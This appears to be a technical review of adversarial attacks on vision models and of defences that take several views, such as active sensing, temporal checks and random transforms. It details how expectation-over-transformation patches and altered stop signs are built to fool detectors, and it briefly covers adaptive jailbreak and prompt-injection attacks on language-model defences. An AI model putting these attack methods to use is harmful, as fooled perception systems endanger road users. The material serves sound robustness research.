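# Active sensing and temporal consistency as defences against adversarial inputs

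## Adversarial inputs and the idea of looking again

An adversarial input is an image, object or signal that someone has designed to make an AI system err. Much of the research on such inputs concerns models that take a single still image as input. Cars, robots and security cameras instead receive a stream of frames, often from several sensors, and some of them can move to get a better look. Active sensing and temporal consistency checks are defences that exploit this difference. In active sensing, the system acts to obtain its next observation, for example by moving its camera or sending out a pulse of light. A temporal consistency check raises an alarm when outputs or images from different moments conflict. Both defences rest on the hope that an attacker who can spoil one view of a scene will find it much harder to spoil several.

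### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda. A neural network classified the photograph correctly, but after researchers added a faint pattern to the pixels, it classified the image as a gibbon with high confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person.

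The mathematics is short. A classifier has weights θ, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far its output for image x is from the correct label y. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large, within a set S of permitted changes:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) based both attack and defence on this maximisation. To harden a network, they train its weights to keep the loss low even for the worst δ in S. A common choice of S lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) mostly used an ε of 0.031 to test defences on small colour photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1,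 that is about eight steps out of 256.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. An adversarial patch is a visible printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region, that causes errors when it is in the scene. Here the attacker limits where the image changes and not how much. The patch p maximises the average of

log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t))

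over many images x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling, where A is the operation that pastes the transformed patch into the image. Optimising for an average over a chosen range of views goes by the name of expectation over transformation (EOT). In the best-known demonstration, a network gave "banana" 97% confidence for a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it. Once the experimenters had put a sticker on the table, the network gave "toaster" 99%. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked far less well. The sticker had its limits too: the experimenters had built it using the network they then fooled, and on another company's phone app it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

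Small perturbations and patches pose different problems for a defence that looks again. Small-perturbation attacks usually assume that the attacker can write directly to the pixels, an assumption that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as common and often implicit. An attacker with that access can, in principle, tailor a new perturbation to every frame. A patch needs no access to the camera, and one patch can appear in many views, but the attacker does not choose the distance, angle or lighting of the next view.

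### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An attacker's simplest aim is to make a system misclassify an input, either as anything wrong or as one particular wrong label. Object detectors, which locate and name the things in a scene, give attackers two more options. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object, such as a pedestrian. An appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there.

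Extra looks do not help equally against attacks that hide a real object and attacks that make a false one appear. If a car brakes on any single detection, an attacker hiding an object must succeed on every frame, while an attacker creating a false object needs to succeed on only one. If the car brakes only after five matching detections in a row, the false object must last for all five, but the hiding attacker need only interrupt the run. For the same reason, an attack success rate, the share of attempts that cause the intended error, means little unless we know whether it counts frames, objects or whole runs.

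Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have the model's structure and weights. In a transfer attack, they build the input on one model and use it on another whose details they do not know, which generally works less well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues' hardened network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against transfer attacks.

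An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and aims to defeat it. Whether an attack is adaptive does not depend on access to the weights. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, assumes an adaptive attacker who knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights, and gets up to ten rounds of trial and error. Conversely, an attack that uses every weight of an image classifier is still non-adaptive if it ignores the detector used alongside it.

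Under Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in security engineering, a defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works and keeps only something small secret, such as a key. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to AI with two conditions on the secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn anew for each input meet these conditions, provided the defence still holds when the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A fixed secret offset added to the model's output does not qualify, because anyone can recover it by subtraction. Several defences that look again at an input depend on being allowed to keep random numbers secret. They can publish the rule for choosing the next crop or pulse of light and keep only the random draw secret.

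### Why a defence needs an attacker who knows about it

Suppose a new detector catches every adversarial example in a standard collection. Whoever made those examples optimised them only to fool a classifier, because the detector did not exist yet. The result shows that old attacks fail, but it is almost no evidence about the next attack, since the next attacker will look for a perturbation δ that both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

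Robustness depends on the worst δ in S, which is usually impossible to compute exactly for a large network. A test attack finds some δ that may not be the worst, so measured robustness tends to be too high, and the overestimate grows as the attack gets weaker. Athalye and colleagues point to the resulting asymmetry, in which an attacker has to find only one successful attack while a defender has to show that none exists.

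Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient, which shows which pixel changes raise the loss. Some of the seven did this by randomly transforming the image first. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had been published with some adaptive test. By March 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*.

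Language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules) and prompt injections (hidden instructions in material that the model reads). The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks raised the success rate per test scenario above 90% for most of them.

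One of the thirteen cases from 2020 involved a temporal consistency check for speech. The defence transcribed a whole recording, then only its opening part, and raised an alarm if the second transcript did not match the start of the first. This was a reasonable approach, because noise tuned to make the full recording yield a false sentence would not necessarily work on a fragment. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it by optimising the noise for the full recording and three opening fragments at once. The defence's designers had tried a similar attack without full success. With the new attack, every recording produced the false sentence and passed the check, even when the detector picked the cut-off point at random. The noise was slightly louder, with a median peak change of 46 units, against 41 without the defence, on a scale of 65,536.

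Tramèr and colleagues say they are not dismissing the techniques behind these defences, only that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test to support it. They also held that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack, but that may change. In the *AutoAdvExBench* trials, which used language models from early 2025 that are now old, the best AI agent succeeded 21% of the time against real research code.

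### Active perception

The idea that a machine should choose its own views is much older than adversarial examples. In *Active Perception*, a University of Pennsylvania technical report, Bajcsy (1988) complained that machine perception was largely static analysis of passively received data. People, by contrast, adjust their pupils, turn their heads and walk round things: "We do not just see, we look." In active perception, as the term came to be used after this work, a system chooses its next observation to learn what it needs. Bajcsy's *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (1989) distinguished this from using an "active sensor" such as radar or sonar, which sends out energy and measures what comes back. An ordinary camera sends out nothing, but a system can use it actively by changing its position or settings according to what it has found so far.

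Also in 1988, Yiannis Aloimonos, Isaac Weiss and Amit Bandyopadhyay made a more mathematical claim. Many problems in vision are ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine one stable answer. In a single photograph, for example, a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. An observer who moves a known distance sideways can tell them apart, because the nearer object shifts more. Aloimonos and his colleagues proved similar results for tasks such as recovering shape from shading or texture. He later summarised the finding in *Active Vision Revisited* (1993), writing that such problems become well-posed when the observer controls the geometry of its own viewing, and that the equations it must solve are linear, whereas a passive observer's are nonlinear.

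*Revisiting active perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2017) later combined these strands into one definition. An active perceiver knows why it wants to sense, and then chooses what to sense and how, when and where to do it. Knowing why is the most important part. A camera that sweeps on a fixed schedule does not qualify, since nothing it has seen affects where it points next. The paper's example of an active perceiver is a robot that cannot find the knife while making a salad, so it moves, or shifts the bowl that hides the knife.

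None of this work was about attackers. Bajcsy and colleagues list twelve reasons to control a camera, including seeing past an obstruction and resolving an ambiguous view, but countering deception is not one of them. Cornelia Fermüller and Yiannis Aloimonos observed that most studies of the time used activity only to make ill-posed problems tractable. Bajcsy's 1989 report does model error, but as sensor noise and disturbance, which, unlike an attack, are not designed to exploit how the observer works.

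The 1988 results show that movement resolves ambiguity, but not that it defeats deception. When a scene is merely ambiguous, a second view adds a new constraint because nobody arranged the scene with that view in mind. A deceiver may have planned for the second view. For movement to help, the attack must lose its effect in some of the views the system can reach, the attacker must be unable to repair it easily, and the system must give more weight to the unaffected views than to the affected ones. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly extends the idea from ambiguity to deception, citing both 1988 papers and training a system to move in response to adversarial patches. Experiments have to determine whether that extension holds.

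### Five ways to get another look

The simplest way to look again is to classify cropped, resized or otherwise altered copies of the image the system already has. The copies add no information about the scene, so they help only if the alterations disrupt the attack. An attacker must therefore make the error survive the whole range of alterations, and EOT was designed to produce such attacks.

Another sensor, such as a second camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or a sensor on another vehicle, adds information. The attacker then has to fool every sensor the system relies on, in ways that are consistent with each other. How hard this is depends on how different the sensors are. Two cameras a few centimetres apart see a printed patch from nearly the same angle, so it may fool both, but its colours need not change the distance a lidar measures. If the system trusts one sensor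 above the rest, the attacker may need to fool only that one.

A system can get another frame just by waiting. The attacker must then sustain the error as distance, angle and lighting change. If the system checks for consistency, the attacker must also make the detected object keep its identity and move plausibly. The benefit depends heavily on how far apart the frames are. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so ten of them may provide little more information than one.

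When the system chooses its viewpoint, the attacker no longer controls how the view changes. A patch designed for drivers approaching along a road may not work from the pavement. To be reliable, the patch has to work from every position the system could reach, or the attacker has to predict where the system will go. The attacker can also try to steer the system towards views that suit the attack, but only in a closed loop, where the system's output changes its movement and so changes what it sees next.

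Finally, the system can emit a test signal, such as light pulses in a random pattern, and check that the right echo returns. An attacker who injects false signals into the sensor would have to produce the correct response quickly, without knowing the pattern beforehand. Of these defences, this comes closest to the cryptographer's use of a fresh secret. However, it doesn't expose a printed patch, which is a real object and reflects the light as any poster would. The echo shows only that an object is there, not whether the system has identified it correctly.

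### Together or separately

How much extra looks help depends on how often they fail together, as well as on how many there are. The chance that an attack spoils two looks is the chance that it spoils the first multiplied by the chance that it spoils the second given that it spoiled the first. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of individual frames, and a system sees ten frames and recovers if even one is clean. If the errors are independent, the attack succeeds against all ten frames about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If the per-frame success rate is the same but the errors always occur together, the attack succeeds 80% of the time and the nine extra frames add no protection.

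Adaptive attackers target that conditional probability directly. In the speech case, once an attacker optimised for all the fragments as well as the whole, they failed together. Tramèr and colleagues found the same with groups of networks that jointly classify one image. One group, trained so that its members would differ from one another, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under attack, but a more thorough attack reduced it to zero. Another group took a majority vote among three networks of different numerical precision, and an attack on the average of their outputs cut its accuracy to 1.5%. The networks in each group all received the same image, however, and a second sensor or a view from another angle may separate the errors in a way that retraining a network does not. For each source of an extra look, the evidence must therefore show whether errors on different looks occur together when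 the attacker knows that the system will look again.

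## How one attack is made to work from many views

### The 2017 dispute

An attack that works from only one distance and angle may do little harm to a system whose camera keeps moving. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, gave this as a reason not to worry about self-driving cars. Earlier researchers had shown that a photograph of a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier, but they had photographed each print only once, from close by. A car approaching a stop sign records many frames. Lu and colleagues argued that if the detector reads most of them correctly, the car will recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over the latest frames.

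To test this, they altered 100 photographs of stop signs with each of three standard attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed the signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the most effective attack cut the share of signs detected from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the same attack had almost no effect, as YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. On one approach it classified the sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Their only test of angle used a single poster about 20 centimetres from the camera. YOLO consistently classified the altered sign as a toilet from one angle and as a stop sign from the others.

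Greater distance did not always help the defender. One attack, which the team had built on a sign classifier, produced coarser patterns and worked better from further away. YOLO detected 70% as many of these altered signs as clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as many at 1.5 metres. The baseline was weak, however, since YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 metres. A bigger limitation is that the team had tuned each perturbation to a single photograph, so the optimisation did not reward it for working from other views. Lu and colleagues left open whether an example could be made to work under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

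Within about a week, Athalye (2017) responded to Lu and colleagues in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website dated 17 July. He agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. Enlarging one such picture of a cat by a factor of just 1.002 made the classifier label it a cat again. But he also presented a cat picture that kept fooling the classifier through random zooms, rotations and shifts, because the optimisation had included those changes. The attacks that Lu and colleagues tested had not been designed to withstand camera movement.

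### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT as a change to the attacker's usual problem. An attacker who wants one image x to receive a chosen wrong label solves

maximise log Pr(target label | x + δ) over all changes δ in S

This formula contains only one view. To cover more, the attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as zooms, rotations and changes in brightness. Each random draw t from T turns the image into a version that a camera might record. The attacker then maximises the average over these draws:

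maximise E[log Pr(target label | t(x + δ))], with t drawn from T

The change δ is the same for every t. This matches the physical case, where someone alters a sign once and cars then see it from wherever they are.

The attacker also has to limit how visible the change is. For a flat image, a cap on how much each pixel may change will do. On a solid object, a change to the surface is visible only from some sides and looks smaller from further away. Anish Athalye, Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok, who later expanded *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to cover solid objects, therefore measured the visible difference d after the transformation and averaged that as well. With a weight λ on visibility, the problem becomes

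maximise E[log Pr(target label | t(x + δ)) − λ · d(t(x + δ), t(x))]

A larger λ gives a fainter change and a weaker attack.

This average usually can't be computed exactly, because T usually contains infinitely many views. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so averaging the gradients over a random sample of views gives a good estimate of the full gradient. The optimisation draws a new sample at every step.

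The last step extends the method from pictures to objects. Now x is the object's surface colouring, and t renders the object as a picture. For a fixed pose and lighting, t is a linear function, Mx + b. The matrix M determines which surface points appear at which pixels and how bright they are, and b is the background. Each pose has a different M, and the optimiser can use these matrices to calculate how each surface point affects the classifier's output, so it can tune one colouring for many poses at once.

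A small example with invented numbers shows what the averaging does. Suppose an attacker can add an amount f of fine pattern and an amount c of coarse pattern to a stop sign, and that f + c, the total visible change, may not exceed 1. The classifier's margin is its score for "stop" minus its score for the best wrong answer, so the attack succeeds in a view if the margin there falls below zero. The clean sign has a margin of 2 in every view. Fine detail has a strong effect close up but blurs away with distance, while the coarse pattern has a moderate effect everywhere:

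- near view: 2 − 4f − 3c
- middle view: 2 − f − 3c
- far view: 2 − 3c

An attacker who considers only the near view puts the whole perturbation into the fine pattern, which lowers the margin in that view by 4 per unit, compared with 3 for the coarse pattern. An attacker who averages the three views puts it all into the coarse pattern, which lowers the average margin by 3 per unit, compared with about 1.7 for the fine pattern.

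| View | Clean sign | Tuned to the near view (f = 1) | Tuned to all three views (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Far | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 0.33 | −1 |

The first pattern succeeds by a wide margin in one view but fails in the other two, so a majority vote defeats it. The second succeeds in all three views by a smaller margin. It also requires a third more visible change, with a total just above 0.67 to fool all three views compared with just above 0.5 to fool the near view alone.

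Athalye and Sutskever tried three ways to make a classifier label a picture of a tabby cat "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at zoom 1. An attack tuned to the five whole-number zooms worked at those five but failed in between. An attack that sampled zooms at random worked across the whole range. An attacker who prepares for only a few camera positions can therefore fail when the camera moves between them, but one who knows the range of positions can avoid this by sampling from all of it.

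Athalye, Engstrom and their colleagues 3D-printed a turtle designed to make a standard classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times while walking around it and raising and lowering the camera. The classifier gave the intended label in 82 photographs of the turtle and 59 of the baseball. In most of the others it still did not name the object correctly, and it often chose something close to the target, such as a revolver or a holster instead of a rifle. A system that waited for one correct view would therefore have had far fewer than 18 chances with the turtle and 41 with the baseball.

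These results are strong evidence about angle but weaker evidence about distance. The optimisation allowed any rotation but varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the furthest view was only 20% further away than the nearest. A car that first detects a sign at 40 metres and passes it at 5 metres covers an eightfold range. The expanded paper also states that EOT guarantees nothing outside the chosen distribution, and that the distribution can be too wide for any attack to cover. For example, no pattern survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, although no usable camera does this.

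### What each extra view takes from the attacker

Suppose a system accepts a wrong answer only if every view of the object supports it. For each view v, let A(v) be the set of permitted changes that fool the system in that view. The attacker then needs a change that belongs to all of these sets at once, which is to say to their intersection:

A(1) ∩ A(2) ∩ … ∩ A(n)

Adding a view can never make the intersection larger. The intersection may stay about the same size if the new view is almost identical to an old one. It may also shrink, as in the example, where the far view ruled out every pattern with c below 0.67, or become empty, so that no permitted change works.

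A fourth view shows how the last case can arise. Suppose that from the side, the coarse pattern makes the sign look more like a stop sign, and the margin is 2 − 4f + 3c. The attacker can still fool this view alone with f = 1 and c = 0, which gives a margin of −2. But fooling the far view requires c above 0.67, and with that much coarse pattern, fooling the side view requires f above 1. The total visible change would have to exceed 1.67, and the limit is 1, so no single pattern within the limit fools all four views, even though each can be fooled on its own. The defence works under this limit, but an attacker willing to use a more conspicuous pattern, with a total change of 1.7, can still defeat it.

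Adding views protects a system to the extent that the attacker must do something different to fool the new ones. A majority vote is easier to beat than a rule that accepts an answer only when every view agrees on it, because the attacker needs a change that works in just over half of the views.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, argued that for real networks the intersection should be empty, or nearly so. Networks are accurate on ordinary images, so the images that fool them must be rare, yet a pattern that keeps working as the distance and two viewing angles change needs a continuous three-dimensional "sheet" of such errors. Lu and colleagues suggested that errors might line up in this way because a network trained on many views of each object learns to give the same answer from different angles, and this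 consistency might carry over to its wrong answers. They thought this possible but unproved. For the one striking result on road signs they had seen, they preferred a simpler explanation, that its designers had cropped the images in a way that removed most of the effect of distance and angle.

The printed turtle is good evidence for the explanation they doubted, at least for classifiers. A detector is harder to fool in one respect, because it has to find the object before labelling it and draws its box slightly differently each time. The pattern must therefore also work when it shifts randomly within the box. Lu and colleagues counted these shifts as another set of views that an attack must cover.

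The wider the range of views an attack must cover, the larger the change the attacker has to make. The expanded version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports that covering rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller change than covering rotation, shifts and zoom together, and that solid objects generally need larger changes than flat images. Lu and colleagues made the same point about OpenAI's adversarial cat images. The image that still worked when zoomed had slightly blurred fur that few people would notice, but the tampering was obvious in the one that also worked when rotated.

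### Patches that work in any scene

A patch has to work whatever else is in the picture, so Brown and colleagues averaged over background scenes as well as views. Their explanation for why the patch works is that a classifier must give each picture a single label, so it learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch is far more salient to the network than any real object.

Brown and colleagues tried each patch size on 400 test images, placing the patch at random. To fool a network that they had not used in the design, they needed a much larger patch than an attack on one known image needs. They contrast this with earlier work in which changing one pixel, about 0.1% of a tiny picture, was enough to fool a known network on most images, provided the attacker could tailor the change to each picture and accept any wrong label. The printed sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. The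 physical test was a demonstration, with no success rate by distance or angle, so it does not show how far a camera would have to move to escape the patch.

### Road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tried to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, using either a full-size poster or a few black and white stickers resembling graffiti. Like EOT, their method optimised one change for its average effect over many views. They included real photographs of signs among those views because simulated transformations can miss physical effects.

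The team first photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The poster and one sticker design produced the target label from all 15 positions. A second sticker design, made to look like graffiti lettering, did so from 10, and all five of its failures were within 10 feet of the sign. An attack can therefore stop working as the camera approaches, but this helps a defender only if there is still time to brake. In a drive-by test that started about 250 feet from the sign, at up to 20 mph, the poster produced the target label in every sampled frame and the first sticker design in 84.8% of them. On a second classifier, a similar sticker design succeeded from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of drive-by frames.

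They photographed the sign from a narrower range of angles as the distance increased: up to 60 degrees off centre at 5 feet, up to 30 degrees at 10 feet, up to 15 degrees at 15 and 20 feet, and only from straight ahead at 25 feet and beyond. These views are a fair sample of what a driver on a straight road sees, but they give little evidence of how the attack would affect a robot or a second car looking at the sign from across the junction.

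Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random crops, the share of images that received the target label fell to 70% on one classifier and 60% on the other, although at least 90% still received some wrong label. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. This was a fair objection to claims about self-driving cars, which need detectors, but it was also a test of transfer, because the signs had been designed for small classifiers and not to fool a detector. In October 2017, Lu and colleagues wrote that there was still no evidence of a pattern that could fool a detector.

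Two months later, three of the same four researchers had made an attack that worked from many views. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and optimised a single pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across frames from 12 of them. When they digitally inserted patterns made this way into the videos, the attack also worked on approaches not used in the design. Across all the approaches, the detector found the unaltered signs in all 110 frames, but found signs with the first pattern in only 1 of 110. Every pattern that worked across views was large and obvious, whereas a tiny change had been enough to fool the detector on a single image.

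Printed signs fooled the detector less often than digital ones. Two of the three patterns worked only occasionally in print, and only the most extreme one worked with any regularity. The counts below show the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign with that pattern, in a darker and a brighter print. The figures in brackets are for an unaltered sign.

| Print and background | Far | Medium | Near |
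|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, trees | 0 of 17 (17 of 17) | 4 of 14 (14 of 14) | 8 of 11 (11 of 11) |
| Bright, trees | 0 of 17 (11 of 17) | 1 of 11 (11 of 11) | 0 of 7 (7 of 7) |
| Dark, sky | 14 of 27 (20 of 27) | 3 of 13 (13 of 13) | 26 of 27 (27 of 27) |
| Bright, sky | 0 of 28 (0 of 24) | 0 of 13 (2 of 13) | 22 of 24 (18 of 24) |

In three of the four rows, the detector recovers as the car gets close, and Lu and colleagues' statistical analysis also found that nearby signs are hard to hide. The exception is the bright print against trees, which the detector almost never found at any distance. The far and medium counts in the bottom row are weak evidence, because the detector also missed nearly all the unaltered signs. Lighting and background, which a defender cannot control, evidently matter as much as distance. The pattern was also less effective on YOLO, which the team had not used to design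 it. At medium distance, YOLO found the dark print against the sky in 11 of 13 frames, while Faster R-CNN found it in 3.

When the team confined the change to small stickers on one part of the sign, it sometimes hid distant signs but never medium or near ones, and the same approach did not work on faces. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), by Eykholt and several colleagues, reports that the changes that had fooled classifiers were not enough to fool detectors. It describes an extended method that produced posters and stickers to make a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles. *ShapeShifter* (2018), by Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, also fooled a detector with a physical sign, using changes that its designers call overt and expect most people to notice.

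*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, argues that an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed has easier options, such as putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down. A self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind and vandals also remove them. This is a good argument against treating hidden stop signs as a special danger, but it applies less well to attacks that make a system read a different sign or see an object that isn't there, which a bag cannot do. Brown and colleagues note that many systems run with nobody checking each input, and that a person who does see a patch may take it for art. Even so, a pattern that must be large and garish to work from many views is easier for a road crew to spot and remove.

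Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) came closest to a test on a real car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They attacked a production car's speed-sign reader without knowing its internal workings, which made theirs a transfer attack. They used EOT to design about 1,500 altered speed signs on their own classifier, displayed them on a television screen, and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. A different classifier, standing in for the car's, then scored each sign. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the clean sign correctly, and the team chose a small set of these to print.

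About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car as it drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. This rate covers only signs that had survived the screening, so it doesn't measure the chance that an arbitrary altered sign will work. The team counted a sign as a success if the car displayed the wrong limit or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, as sometimes happened, and as a failure if the car displayed nothing. The signs that worked did so on almost every lap, at different speeds, lane positions and times of day. This consistency is more worrying than the 40% for a defence based on looking again, because a second pass would rarely have corrected the first. A system that stores signs from earlier drives, or compares images from several cameras, would be a harder test for the attack.

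### Preparing for the worst view

EOT maximises an average, and a good average can hide a bad view. If a pattern gives margins of −4, −4 and +1 in three views, its average is a comfortable −2.3, but a system that needs only one clean view will still recover. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed an attack that deals with this directly, which they call maxima over transformation (MaxOT). In place of random views, it searches for those in which the attack currently does worst, and improves the attack there:

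minimise over attacks: the maximum over subsets T* of T of E[loss(t(attack), target label)], with t drawn from T*

The loss is high when the system does not give the target label. MaxOT works on a varied set of bad views at once, because a search for the single worst view easily gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss. EOT can leave the attack outside a hard-to-reach set A(v), and therefore outside the intersection, if the attack does well enough from other views. MaxOT instead keeps working on the sets that the attack has not yet entered.

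Miao and colleagues compared EOT and MaxOT on networks that classify point clouds, the sets of measured surface points that a 3D scanner produces. The attacks made small changes to an object's shape that were meant to keep working when the object was rotated. MaxOT raised the success rate from 76% to 83% on one network, from 74% to 84% on a second and from 66% to 72% on a third, with almost no difference in how much the shape changed. They then 3D-printed 50 objects made with each method and scanned them. The success rate on the first network was 72.36% for EOT and 80.12% for MaxOT. These rates cannot be shares of 50 objects, so they presumably count several scans or samples of each. The gain was modest, and about a fifth of attempts still failed even though MaxOT had been optimised against the worst rotations it could find. The result does not show how well MaxOT would work against a camera,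 because a scanner measures shape and ignores colour.

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a more thorough camera test than the one with the turtle and the baseball. The team printed 20 objects, each designed to make one of two classifiers give a chosen wrong label. They slowly circled each object with a smartphone for about 20 seconds, collecting 200 frames, and repeated this against three backgrounds. Averaged over the objects, the classifier gave the chosen label in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the background and the classifier attacked.

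Those rates are for the classifiers the team used to design the objects. In simulation, the objects also fooled other classifiers, in 52% to 89% of rendered images for objects designed on one network and 36% to 71% for those designed on the other. An older method, which adjusted the colour of each surface point directly, succeeded over 99% of the time on the network used to design the object but less than 10% of the time on any other. Huang and colleagues instead adjusted the settings of a neural model that generates the surface colours, and the resulting patterns look more like natural markings than noise. Here too, the success rate fell when they forced the object to stay closer to its original appearance.

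At a success rate of 76% to 92%, the classifier does not give the attacker's label in between 17 and 47 of the 200 frames, though its label may still be wrong. How useful those frames are depends on where they fall. If they are scattered round the object, a step in almost any direction will soon reach one. If they all lie in a single arc, a robot that starts on the opposite side may have to walk halfway round the object before it sees a reason to doubt its first answer. Huang and colleagues give the average over the whole circle, which is consistent with either case.

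## Random transformations, crops and glimpses of a single image

A system with only one photograph can make many views of it by resizing it, cropping it, adding noise or examining one part at a time, although it cannot see the object from a new angle. These defences need few resources and no new hardware, so researchers have tried many of them and attacked them more thoroughly than any other defence based on a second look.

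### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an ordinary classifier. The first enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels. The second places the result at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas and fills the border with zeros. Together, the steps can produce 12,528 versions of each image. The network classifies one of them and needs no retraining.

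The idea was that an attack that takes many small optimisation steps produces a perturbation so specific to one network and one alignment of pixels that a slight shift makes it ineffective. Enlarging the image by one pixel, from 330 to 331, raised a network's accuracy against one such attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. The full defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the network.

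Xie and colleagues then gave the attacker more and more knowledge of the defence. The first three rows below show their results for one network, Inception-v3, against the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong iterative method. The last row shows the result when Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to the same defence.

| What the attacker optimised for | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| The network without the defence | 96.9% |
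| One fixed size and position | 97.4% |
| 21 fixed sizes and positions | 62.9% |
| Random draws from all sizes and positions (EOT) | 0.0% |

The differences between rows are only roughly comparable, because the rows use different sets of images and the last uses a different attack with its own limit on pixel changes. In the original tests, a cruder attack did more damage than the Carlini–Wagner attack. It takes one large step, was also aimed at 21 patterns, and cut accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues took that figure as their starting point and reduced accuracy to zero with a slightly smaller limit on pixel changes. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong label on all ten random draws.

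An attacker can prepare for all 12,528 patterns, which Xie and colleagues had dismissed as "computationally impossible", without going through them one by one. EOT samples a few at each step, and because the patterns resemble one another, a perturbation that works on a large enough sample works on the rest. According to Athalye and colleagues, the 21-pattern attack did worse because it overfitted to its fixed patterns, much like the attack tuned to five whole-number zoom levels.

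Athalye and colleagues also used EOT to defeat random cropping and rescaling, one of several transformations that another team had proposed. That team had credited its success largely to attackers not knowing the random draw. Athalye and colleagues did not know the draw either, but their attack needed only the distribution it came from.

The randomised classifier, combined with a network hardened by training on adversarial examples, had also come second among 107 entries in a public contest in 2017. The combination scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, while the hardened network alone scored 0.773. So random resizing does stop many attacks made without it in mind, and a defender who faces only such attacks benefits from it with almost no extra computation.

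### The barrage of random transforms

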